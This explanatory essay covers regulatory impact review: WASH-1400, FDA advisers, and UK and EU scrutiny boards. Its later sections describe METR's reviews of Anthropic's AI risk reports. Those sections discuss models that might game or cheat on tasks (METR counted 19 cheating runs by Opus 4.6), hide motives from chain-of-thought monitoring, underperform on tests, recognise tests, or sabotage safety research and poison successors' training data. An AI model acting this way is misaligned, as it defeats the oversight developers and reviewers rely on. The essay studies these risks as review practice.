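In *Continuity, Change, and Priorities* (2013), Jerry Ellig, Patrick McLaughlin and John Morrall scored the analyses for major rules that agencies proposed in 2008, 2009 and 2010, and how far each agency explained its use of the analysis. The quality was generally low but varied widely. More liberal agencies tended to produce better analysis under George W. Bush, and more conservative ones did so under Barack Obama. This is probably because an agency can get a rule through with a worse analysis when the White House already likes its plans. If that is right, reviewers have the least influence over the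 rules that an administration cares about most, and the British bills fit this pattern.

The scorers could measure use only from what agencies wrote, which is an obvious weakness. An agency can claim that the analysis guided a choice it had already made. It can also change a rule because of an early draft of the analysis and never mention it.

In *The Triumph of Regulatory Politics* (2012), Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall examined about a hundred major rules from the 2000s to test whether those whose benefit-cost analyses contained more information had higher net benefits (benefits minus costs). They found no correlation. Politics seemed to matter more, since rules that attracted few public comments tended to have higher net benefits.

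Shapiro and Morrall's result is a reason to doubt that more analysis improves rules, but it's not strong proof that analysis doesn't help, because the net benefits came from the agencies' own estimates. If a careful agency correctly finds net benefits of $40 million for one rule, and a careless agency reports $40 million for a rule worth $10 million, the two rules look equally good in the data even though the careful agency's rule is better. Careless analysis could therefore hide the effect that Shapiro and Morrall were looking for.

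### The reactor study that lost its headline number

A much clearer case of a regulator accepting an adverse review concerns a risk assessment rather than a cost estimate. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study.

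Hardly any serious reactor accidents had happened, so his team couldn't estimate the risk by counting them. Instead they drew event trees, which trace how one failure might lead to another, and fault trees, which show the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could disable a safety system. They estimated the probability of each small failure and combined these estimates to calculate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. In an executive summary for the general reader, they compared the danger from 100 reactors with other dangers and found it about equal to the danger from meteorites.

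Critics attacked both the figures and the summary, and in 1977 the commission asked a group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to review the study. In September 1978 the group reported that the basic method was sound and a real advance, and that the commission should use it more. The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was confident that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

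One reason was that a single event could disable several parts at once. Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in a million attempts. If every failure has a shared cause, such as a flood in the room where both pumps stand, they fail together once in 1,000 attempts. The true rate could be anywhere between these two, which differ by a factor of 1,000.

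For some problems of this kind, Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the extremes, which is the square root of their product. For the two pumps, that gives about once in 32,000 attempts. Nothing about pumps or floods makes this middle value the right one. The Lewis group objected to such procedures, to the thin data on how often parts failed, and to some of the statistics. A study that relies on many guesses like this can easily give a final range that is too narrow.

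The group also called the study inscrutable. It thought the executive summary described the report poorly and that people had misused the summary in arguments about whether reactors were safe.

In January 1979 the commission accepted the main findings. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and agreed that the peer review of the original study had been inadequate. It also said it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident reliable. Its staff could still use the parts of the study whose data and methods were good enough.

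The commission accepted the review about as fully as a reviewer can hope for, but it gave up little by doing so. Reactor licences depended mainly on engineering rules, such as requirements for backup systems, and not on Rasmussen's probabilities, so the commission could abandon those probabilities without closing any reactors. An organisation would find it harder to accept such a review if its permission to operate depended on the number being reviewed.

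On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency supply. WASH-1400, the reactor risk study led by Norman Rasmussen, had identified small leaks, ordinary disturbances and human error as important sources of risk. The Lewis group's review of the study had pointed this out, and had said that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's research and regulation did not reflect it. The commission disowned the study's estimate of total risk within four months of the review, about ten weeks before the accident, but it had not yet acted on the more useful findings about where the risk came from. After the accident, it began to rely on Rasmussen's methods much more.

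### How often the drug regulator overrules its advisers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not have to follow its advisory committees, but many of them vote in public, so it is possible to count how often the agency departs from their advice. The committees usually vote on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks or whether the FDA should approve it, so they come closer to the decision than the UK and EU panels do.

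Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross (2019) studied votes by FDA advisory committees from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In three-quarters of those disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than the committee. Daval and colleagues (2023) studied votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found that the FDA approved 97% of the applications its committees had supported and about a third of those they had voted against.

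The FDA seems cautious in one of these results and permissive in the other, probably in part because the studies covered different kinds of decision. Some of the approvals after a negative vote also came later, and the company may have run another trial in the meantime. In that case, the FDA was not really overruling its advisers, because they had not seen the new evidence.

How often the FDA agrees with its advisory committees is also a poor measure of their influence. The FDA's staff and the committee examine the same trials, and the staff brief the committee before it votes, so the FDA's decisions would often match the votes even if it ignored them. The best evidence of influence would be cases in which the staff leaned one way, the committee voted the other way, and the FDA then followed the committee.

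### Delay, and advice that arrives too late

Critics say scrutiny panels slow governments down. Pircher (2023), in *The EU’s Commission Regulatory Scrutiny Board*, argues that the Board has a veto in practice, and that second negative opinions delay laws and polarise lawmakers. She recommends ending the veto and thinks the Board doesn't need to label its opinions positive or negative at all.

The Commission is right that the Board has no formal veto. A proposal can go ahead after two negative opinions, and the record for 2021 and 2022 supports this. But a department still has to find a senior politician willing to push its proposal through, and some departments may prefer to wait or to weaken the proposal.

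The Commission says that the Board usually needs four weeks for an opinion. It found no correlation between a negative first opinion and delay among the initiatives in its 2022 work programme, but it also tells departments to leave time for a resubmission when they plan. If a department allows two extra months and uses them, its proposal arrives on schedule but still takes two months longer. The Commission's finding therefore shows that negative opinions don't usually make proposals late, but it doesn't show that they add no time.

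A delay of a few weeks is probably acceptable for a law that may last for decades, but it matters more in an emergency. Gibson told the Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee that Britain was right to impose sanctions on Russia quickly and assess them afterwards, since the lessons from one round could inform the next.

A more serious objection is that the review often comes after the decision. The committee complained in 2023 that more departments were submitting assessments late, some after the bill had reached Parliament. Baroness Randerson, a member of the Lords committee, said she and her colleagues had seen some assessments that seemed to support decisions already taken. Gibson shared the concern, saying that an assessment loses most of its benefit if the department has already settled on a policy.

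A department can work backwards from its conclusion without lying. If the minister wants one of three options and nobody wants the other two, officials have much more reason to look for evidence about the first. Each figure in the assessment may be accurate, and a reviewer who checks only the figures will then pass it. She also has to ask which options the department left out and whether it gave the two unwanted ones a fair chance.

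Britain responded in its September 2023 framework by having the committee look at the options earlier. Gibson welcomed the change because the committee could now influence ministers' choice instead of checking the numbers afterwards. But the government did not want compulsory scrutiny at both stages, so most final assessments lost their independent check. A modest proposal could pass at the options stage and then grow. Under the framework, a department will probably have to resubmit if the original reasoning no longer fits, but in practice this depends on somebody noticing the mismatch.

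The rules also exempt some measures. Gibson saw no justification for the exemption of building safety regulations, which arose after the Grenfell Tower fire in London. He was less concerned about the increase in the review threshold from £5 million to £10 million a year in costs to business, because he preferred to spend his committee's time on large measures. He expected the increase to reduce the number of assessments by no more than 10%.

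### The charge of bias towards business

Pircher's other main charge is that the Board favours large industries over workers and the environment. Her study was commissioned by the Vienna Chamber of Labour, which represents employees, and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns against lobbyists' influence. She drew on the Board's documents, press articles, reports by interest groups and seven interviews. Her cases include a law the Board had criticised, on companies' responsibility for abuses in their supply chains, and laws on the right to repair and minimum wages.

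She concludes that the Board's structure and priorities imply that it "potentially exerts a biased influence". This claim is cautious, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger one, because she set out to present the Board's main critics in selected cases, and people who lost an argument with the Board will have complaints about it. To show bias, she would need to compare proposals with equally good analysis and find that the Board more often rejected the ones that business disliked.

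Corporate Europe Observatory, another group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2023 about the Board's contacts with lobbyists and its lack of environmental and social expertise. The European Commission replied that members may explain the Board's general role to outside groups but may not discuss individual proposals with them. If a lobbyist writes about a proposal, the secretariat sends a standard letter in reply. The Commission defended choosing members for their analytical skill and said the Board checks whether departments have assessed all relevant economic, social and environmental effects.

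The Commission also cited its guidance as a sign of balance. The guidance lists 35 kinds of impact and marks 27 as mainly economic, 18 as mainly environmental and 16 as mainly social, with many in more than one group. These counts are weak evidence of either balance or imbalance, because they don't show how hard the Board presses a department on each kind of impact.

Its answer about lobbyists deals well with the worry that someone is privately influencing the members, but it does not address bias in the standard itself. A company can usually document what a new rule costs it, while the value of cleaner air or safer work is harder to price. If reviewers insist on figures with sources, they will tend to get better figures for the costs than for the benefits, however fair-minded they are. Britain's old framework built this bias into its rules, since a poor estimate of business costs could earn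 a final assessment a red rating but a poor account of the benefits to everyone else could not.

The British results don't look like a simple preference for business, however. The measures with red ratings include new rights for workers, but also the strikes bill and a 2015 plan to let employers hire agency staff during strikes, both of which unions opposed. A change to the capital rules for insurers also got a red rating. A panel that emphasises business costs can evidently give a red rating even to a measure meant to help business, if the government hasn't done the calculations. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for all the EU Board's opinions, which would test Pircher's claim better than more interviews would.

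### The attempt to abolish the UK committee

In early 2026 the British government considered abolishing its committee. City AM reported that the prime minister, Keir Starmer, had complained in a speech about "checkers and blockers" who stopped ministers from delivering, and that eight business groups had written to defend the committee, pointing out that it was cheap and only advisory. On 17 March a Treasury official, Jessica Glover, told members of Parliament that there was no decision yet. *UK govt considers axing regulatory watchdog; signals no final decision* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports her saying that the committee played an important role, but that the government was looking at whether it had slowed reforms.

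The committee can't stop a bill, and several governments have ignored its red ratings, so it is hard to see how it could block much reform. It may have delayed reforms by a few weeks at a time. It certainly embarrassed ministers, and a government might want to abolish it for that reason, but that is a different complaint from saying that it blocks reform.

Pircher's argument would also predict the support from business groups, because they have an interest in keeping a body that scrutinises the costs of regulation. But Sense About Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence, and the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) also defended the committee, in a letter to Starmer on 8 April (Sense About Science and RSS, 2026). They valued the committee for finding significant errors in calculations, among other things, and urged him to discuss any plan to abolish it with the public and Parliament.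 The RSS was especially worried about reports that the government would replace the committee with an internal spot-check of assessments.

A spot-check could work if officials picked the assessments at random and published the results. Tax authorities audit only a fraction of returns, but the risk of an audit still makes people more careful. However, the checkers would work for the same government as the people who wrote the assessments, and without publication nobody outside that government would know what they had found. The committee's power comes almost entirely from other people being able to read its opinions.

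In October, Kingman and Vadera (2026) argued for the opposite course in *Taming Leviathan*. They want much less regulation and stronger independent scrutiny by the committee. They proposed a new Better Regulation Executive at the centre of government, with an outside chair, to challenge departments' proposals and cut existing rules.

The government took up something like the second idea in November. According to ABC Money's *William Sargent becomes chair of Better Regulation Executive* (2026), the chancellor, John Healey, restored a body of that name at the Budget, with a target of cutting the administrative cost of regulation by 25%, or £5.6 billion a year. Sargent's job is to find outdated or duplicate rules and press departments to change them. Deciding which rules to change is a judgement about policy, so his work doesn't replace the committee's scrutiny.

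The committee seems to have survived so far. On 24 November Gibson was still publishing its findings, threatening to write to the heads of slow departments, and promising to keep reporting on their progress. It is less clear whether ministers decided to keep the committee or never made a decision.

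## How to review an AI developer's risk report

Bowman and colleagues wrote Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 partly to practice internal and external review before the company's policy required a report of this kind. METR was the external reviewer, and by November 2026 it had reviewed four more of Anthropic's reports or sections of them. METR usually recorded what it asked for, what Anthropic provided and what it couldn't check, so other reviewers can copy the procedure and see its weaknesses.

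### Find the claims that carry the conclusion

The reviewer begins by turning a long report into a list of claims. METR's list for the pilot has 16. Three are conclusions: that Claude Opus 4 added very little to the risk of catastrophe, that the risk was also low for other models the report covered, and that Opus 4.1 was one of those models. Three more are Anthropic's general claims about the model's reliability, its ability to hide its reasoning, and its goals. For each of nine routes to disaster, there is a claim that the route contributed little risk. The last claim is that if every route contributes little, the total risk is low.

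Reviewers can easily overlook a joining claim because it can seem too obvious to check. This one fails if there is a tenth route that nobody listed.

The reviewer then looks for the claims that the conclusion depends on. She can find them by supposing that each claim in turn is false and asking whether the conclusion still follows. For instance, Anthropic cited the fact that outsiders could trick Opus 4 with hostile instructions as a sign that the model was unreliable at complex tasks. METR thought this was very weak evidence, since a model can be both easy to trick and very capable. But METR still agreed that the model was unreliable at such tasks, a claim that didn't depend on this evidence.

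METR also complained that Anthropic had not said which of its evidence was critical. Without that information, a reviewer has to guess, and may spend a week on a remark that isn't important to the developer's argument.

A report can also omit a claim that its conclusion depends on. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and listed the assumptions that had to remain true for its conclusion to cover future models. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wanted the list to include the assumption that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, possibly with weaker safeguards. The pilot had included this assumption. Without it, Anthropic had a much weaker case that its model would not sabotage research at another company.

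### Get the full text

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR its draft risk report, including the passages it planned to redact and their replacement text. A reviewer with only the public version can't tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or the weakest step in the argument.

Anthropic also shared sample data from its earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. It let METR talk to Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of Opus 4. It gave METR a draft review by its Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's safety arguments. An internal review like this is probably one of the most useful things to ask for, because the internal team knows the company's systems and has already searched for weak points.

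### Ask for assurances in writing

METR then sent an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that a reviewer asks the developer to confirm or deny in writing. It had used a similar one when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5. The checklist for Anthropic had ten assumptions, each of which needed a short explanation as well as an answer. They covered five main subjects:

- **Suppressed abilities.** Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce the abilities under assessment.
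- **Access.** METR knew about any tool, setting or new technique that would make the model much more capable, and could get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen.
- **Readable reasoning.** Anthropic had no reason to think that the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts, looked misleadingly innocent. It had not trained the model to write reasoning that people would approve of, or penalised it for writing about deception. The model also did not do so much computation between words that it could work out a complex plan unseen.
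- **Honest effort.** Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly on a test at any stage of training, and somebody had been running monitoring that should have caught it.
- **Nothing left out.** Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model could be.

An outsider would struggle to discover most of these facts by testing the model. A company can also leave an awkward fact out of a report without lying, but that is harder to do when someone asks about it directly. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

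After reading the answers and the unredacted draft, METR asked for more detail on five points, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI" persona in early versions of the model, and how it had calculated the growth in computing effort between models. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic replied that it had received no whistleblowing reports of failures to follow its policy on sabotage risks.

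The fifth question, about the chain of thought, had the largest visible effect. Anthropic first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and later published information about the problem when it released another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

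If training penalises a model for writing about bad intentions, the model may keep those intentions but learn to leave them out of its reasoning. Similarly, if a shop reads its employees' messages and dismisses anyone who writes about stealing, employees will soon stop mentioning theft but may continue to steal. The manager can then no longer learn much from the lack of such messages. Anthropic's case relied partly on reading the model's reasoning, so an error about the training weakened the case.

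METR found this problem by asking for the details behind an answer, without running a new experiment. Whoever wrote the first answer apparently hadn't looked closely enough, though there is no sign of dishonesty. A reviewer who accepted the completed checklist would have missed the problem.

### Check the answers with staff

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, since people who have read those answers may just repeat them. Anthropic used its internal messaging system to ask for volunteers with relevant knowledge, and METR could also contact other employees privately.

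METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published its review, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is very little evidence. If one in ten of the relevant staff knows that an answer is wrong and would say so, a single interview has a 10% chance of uncovering the mistake, while ten interviews have about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volunteers may also be unusually loyal or unusually worried, so the reviewer should choose at least some of the interviewees herself.

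### Rate each claim

METR gives each claim up to three ratings. Adequacy of information measures whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and included what it could easily have supplied. Analytical rigour measures whether the reasoning supports the claim. Agreement measures how far the reviewers themselves agree with the claim, and they may use evidence from outside the report to decide.

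These were some of the ratings in October 2025:

| Claim about Opus 4 | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| It contributes very little to catastrophic risk | Non-critical issue | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| It is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| It can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
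| It is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals | Non-critical issue | Sufficient | Mostly agree |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |
| Poisoning later models' training data adds little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical issue | Agree |

The ratings drew on a list of issues, each either minor or significant. One of the three significant issues in the final version followed from the discovery about training. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not hide bad motives on a complex task without writing out its reasoning. METR thought the model could have learned not to mention such motives, much as a person follows a habit without thinking about it.

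For similar reasons, METR thought the model might be able to recognise a test without writing that it had, which would make Anthropic's tests of its behaviour less reliable. The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. If the company took no precautions, an existing model might conceivably do either. METR still agreed that the overall risk was very low, because of its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4.

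METR's scale has a flaw that other reviewers shouldn't copy. An issue counts as "critical" only if it makes the reviewers significantly disagree with the report's main conclusion, but reviewers may believe the conclusion for reasons that the developer never gave. If the second engineer knows that 40-tonne lorries crossed the county bridge all last summer, she will agree that it is safe. On METR's scale, she then couldn't call the light-lorry test a critical problem, even if it was the first engineer's only evidence.

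METR's May 2026 review of Anthropic's argument about automated research concluded that the evidence was inadequate, but its table contains no critical ratings. METR said that without outside evidence it would likely have asked for much more information, and would have called some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A reader who looked only at the coloured labels would have got too favourable an impression of Anthropic's report. It would be better to call an issue critical if it makes the developer's argument fail, and to record the reviewers' own beliefs in the agreement column.

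### Judge the redactions

Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions without revealing what they contained. METR considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, and whether the company's interest in secrecy justified the loss to the public. It also considered whether any removed text was material to its disagreements with the report. Outsiders most need to know this last point, because they can't judge the argument from the public version if material text is missing.

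The redactions in the pilot were fairly small, and Anthropic marked each one where it occurred. They covered technical details of how it filtered data and trained models, how its models differed, and the state of its internal research. METR confirmed the markings, so readers could be reasonably sure that nothing else had been removed.

METR found that only two of the removed items were material to its assessment: an estimate of how much more computing effort had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and a description of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold them but recommended summarising them. Anthropic added a statement that it had shared them with METR. Readers still couldn't check the information, but they knew what kind it was and who had seen it.

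The report on Opus 4.6 had five redactions. Anthropic labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR thought that operational security was also a reason for the public safety redaction, and that Anthropic could publish some of the information in one redacted passage with little downside.

A company can avoid this kind of scrutiny by leaving a fact out of the report from the start, so that there is nothing to redact. Anthropic's argument about automated research had no redactions for METR to judge, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had not published in full. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that material out. Future reviewers should ask about all the unpublished evidence an argument uses, even if it never appeared in a draft.

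### Publish the first review as well as the update

A developer that sees a draft review will often fix its report before anyone else reads the criticism. This improves the report but can hide what was wrong with it. METR gave only the number of issues in its earlier review of the pilot, so outsiders can't compare the two versions.

METR handled its review of the Opus 4.6 risk report better. It began work on 11 February 2026 and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic shared a revised report on 3 March, and METR reviewed that version too. METR published both reviews and recommended the first, because it covered the report as METR originally received it (METR, 2026).

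After the revision, METR removed two significant and six minor issues from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, although other stages of training might also produce them. In the second version, also titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR fully agreed that Anthropic's training methods were relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, having only mostly agreed before. It remained uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests.

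Other people can also build on a published review. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk*, a shorter guide, copies METR's list of the nine routes and encourages others to read such reports and say whether they agree.

### Two reviews of Opus 4.6

METR's March and May reviews both concern Opus 4.6 but cover different dangers. In March, METR examined the risk that the model would sabotage something on its own initiative. It agreed that this risk was very low but not negligible, but doubted several of the claims supporting that conclusion. It thought the model might have recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests, and it found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do without human help.

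METR also knew of bad behaviour that made it less confident that Anthropic's tests had caught everything. While measuring how long a task the models could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its equipment and had not looked for cheating in the same way each time.

METR said it would have been less confident in the conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Public use is good evidence against frequent and obvious faults, since many people would run into them. It is weaker evidence against misbehavior that is rare or that happens only when the model has an unusual opportunity. In the February version of its report, Anthropic limited its overall assessment to the model's use inside the company, where a model might be able to tamper with its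 successors, and weeks of harmless use by customers is not much evidence about that risk.

In May the question was whether the model might cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low, but only with the help of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research.

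Anthropic used the same staff survey in both arguments. The sabotage report also relied on tests of the model's goals and on safeguards such as monitoring. The survey's faults mattered much more in the argument about automated research, where it was the main evidence.

### The survey of 16 employees

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show how capable it was, so Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 employees. Among other things, Anthropic asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with this evidence.

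The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 1% would have had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45%, so sixteen such answers can't show that the risk is very low.

Five of the 16 initially gave a more worrying answer. Three thought the replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but apparently not the others. Following up with only these five could reduce the number of worrying answers but not increase it, even if the conversations were fair. Employees may also feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong here, although it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

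The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title referred to ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's policy, and its first sentence described the survey as a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Employees could easily have worked out which answer was more convenient for the company.

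METR also doubted that people can judge such things well. In an earlier randomised trial, it had found that experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. It was especially sceptical when employees who had not used a model much estimated what it could do at its best. It considered the small sample only a minor issue, which seems right, because asking more people to choose from the same poor set of answers would not have helped much.

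Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. Anthropic treated AI research as an early proxy for other fields, assuming a model could automate it before more dangerous work in areas such as biology. METR thought this was likely, but Anthropic hadn't argued for it. Anthropic also concentrated on full automation, but progress might still become dangerously fast if a model wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of the research.

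The updated review removed just two issues. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five it had contacted never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to say so in the revised report, and to describe the improvements as "modest", as the survey itself had. Given these expected changes, METR had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence. Four significant and three minor issues with the reasoning remained, and METR still considered the evidence inadequate.

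METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and either an answer option for chances below 1% or a space to enter any percentage. It also wanted Anthropic to say how much access each participant had to the model. The company could add evidence that relies less on opinion, such as changes in the efficiency of its algorithms or its spending on research.

### The reviews of the August 2026 report

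Anthropic published its next general risk report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's account of it, the company kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", though with less confidence than before. It raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR reviewed both sections, but in very different ways.

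Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review relatively lightweight. They could check whether the argument was coherent, but were much less likely to catch a mistake in the facts it relied on. Readers should therefore be careful about comparing this review with the pilot, even though both come from METR.

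For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had access to a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come while the risk is still low. A review that rated only the overall risk would have missed the possible threshold crossing.

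On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR therefore included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which is a good way to show readers how much is missing.

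ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable argument, especially if faster progress is the danger. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would be most useful. Outsiders now mostly have to trust METR's judgement, whereas in 2025 they could follow most of the pilot's argument for themselves.

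### Where the procedure fails

Reviewers can't verify many of the answers they receive. In the pilot, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing effort between models, but METR could not directly check the estimates. In March 2026, METR wrote that all five employees who had given worrying answers in a staff survey changed them after Anthropic contacted them. By late April, Anthropic had told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had repeated the error in its review because it had not seen the original replies.

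Reviewers can reduce this problem by asking for raw records instead of summaries, at least for the claims that the report's conclusions depend on. They should also notice when a question covers only what the company knows. For example, several assumptions on METR's checklist are worded this way, including that there are "no known reasons" to think the test results are particularly misleading. A developer that has never looked for such reasons can honestly confirm this, so it would help to also ask what the company did to look for them.

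The procedure also depends on Anthropic's good faith. Anthropic decided what to share, and METR had no power to demand anything else. Employees could read the checklist answers and object, but this would work only if they noticed an error and were willing to contradict their employer. A company that wanted to deceive METR could probably have done so.

Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of both spring 2026 reviews and of the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues. It didn't use the veto, and in the spring METR was free to tell the public that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if it never appeared. Even so, a reviewer who knows the company can block her work may soften her criticism without being asked. METR wanted to limit Anthropic's control over publication to redactions, and by mid-October Anthropic had agreed to this for a METR team with access to its internal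 systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

The developer usually chooses which dangers the report covers, and therefore what the reviewers examine. The pilot included nine routes to disaster, but the report on Opus 4.6 included only eight, omitting the one in which a model sabotages its developer by leaking information. METR accepted that low risk on all eight would mean low sabotage risk overall, and did not discuss the missing route when explaining its disagreements. Reviewers can easily compare each new list with the previous one and ask why anything was removed, but a better precaution is to write their own list of dangers before reading the developer's.

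Reviewers also have limits. METR did not look closely at whether AI research was a good proxy for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas like biology and cybersecurity. It also didn't review the sections of the February report on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have sought wider coverage of the August report by using its authority to request an external review, but Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

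All these reviews also came after release. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR published its review of the pilot in late October. By then it was too late for the review to inform the release decision, though it could still improve the next report.

Reviewing a model after release also makes it easier to agree that the model was safe. In both spring 2026 reviews, METR relied partly on the public's experience with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic couldn't have had when it decided to release the model. Reviewers who report late should therefore state separately what the evidence supported on the day of release and what they believe now. For automated research, METR's conclusion would probably have been much less favourable based only on the evidence available at release. By the time METR sent Anthropic its review in April, there was also a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither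 the February report nor the review covered.

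## How to check the safety evaluations behind a risk report

A well-argued risk report can still rely on a bad test. Once a reviewer knows which claims the conclusion depends on, she should check the safety evaluations behind each one. Doing the checks in the order below saves work, since there is little point in calculating the uncertainty of a test that measures the wrong thing.

| Check | Fault it detects |
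|---|---|
| Does the test measure what the claim names? | A sound result that answers a different question |
| Did the testers get the model's best performance? | "The model cannot" based on a half-hearted attempt |
| How many trials were there, and how wide is the uncertainty? | A small sample mistaken for proof of safety |
| Are the tasks sound, and new to the model? | Scores distorted by broken or memorised tasks |
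| Would another scoring rule change the result? | A conclusion that depends on a scoring choice |
| Could the model recognise the test? | Good behaviour that may not continue in real use |
| When did the developer set the threshold? | A pass mark chosen to fit the score |
| Could an outsider check all this? | Faults hidden by thin reporting |

### Does the test measure what the claim names?

A developer may test what a model knows and then make a claim about what a criminal could do with its help. Construct validity is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles about benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), warns that a high score can be irrelevant or misleading when validity is low.

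In April 2026, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported that pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than all the human experts on static tests, which measure knowledge of biology and biosecurity. The model also did well on agentic tests, in which a model has to carry out a task, but SecureBio called those results less conclusive. The static scores would support a claim about the model's knowledge, but not about whether it could finish a long piece of scientific work.

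The simplest check is to compare the ability described in the claim with a typical task from the evaluation, and ask whether someone could do well at one and badly at the other. Readers couldn't do this for one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, a set of 33 private questions about biological weapons. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* that Anthropic's description doesn't show whether the questions required recall or reasoning and planning. Publishing one sample question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have helped.

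### Did the testers get the model's best performance?

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. It matters most when the developer claims that a model can't do something, because a low score may reflect poor elicitation rather than a lack of ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which single techniques, such as training a model to use tools, raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models.

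The measured success rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If an attacker can recognise a right answer, 67% is a more relevant figure than 20%.

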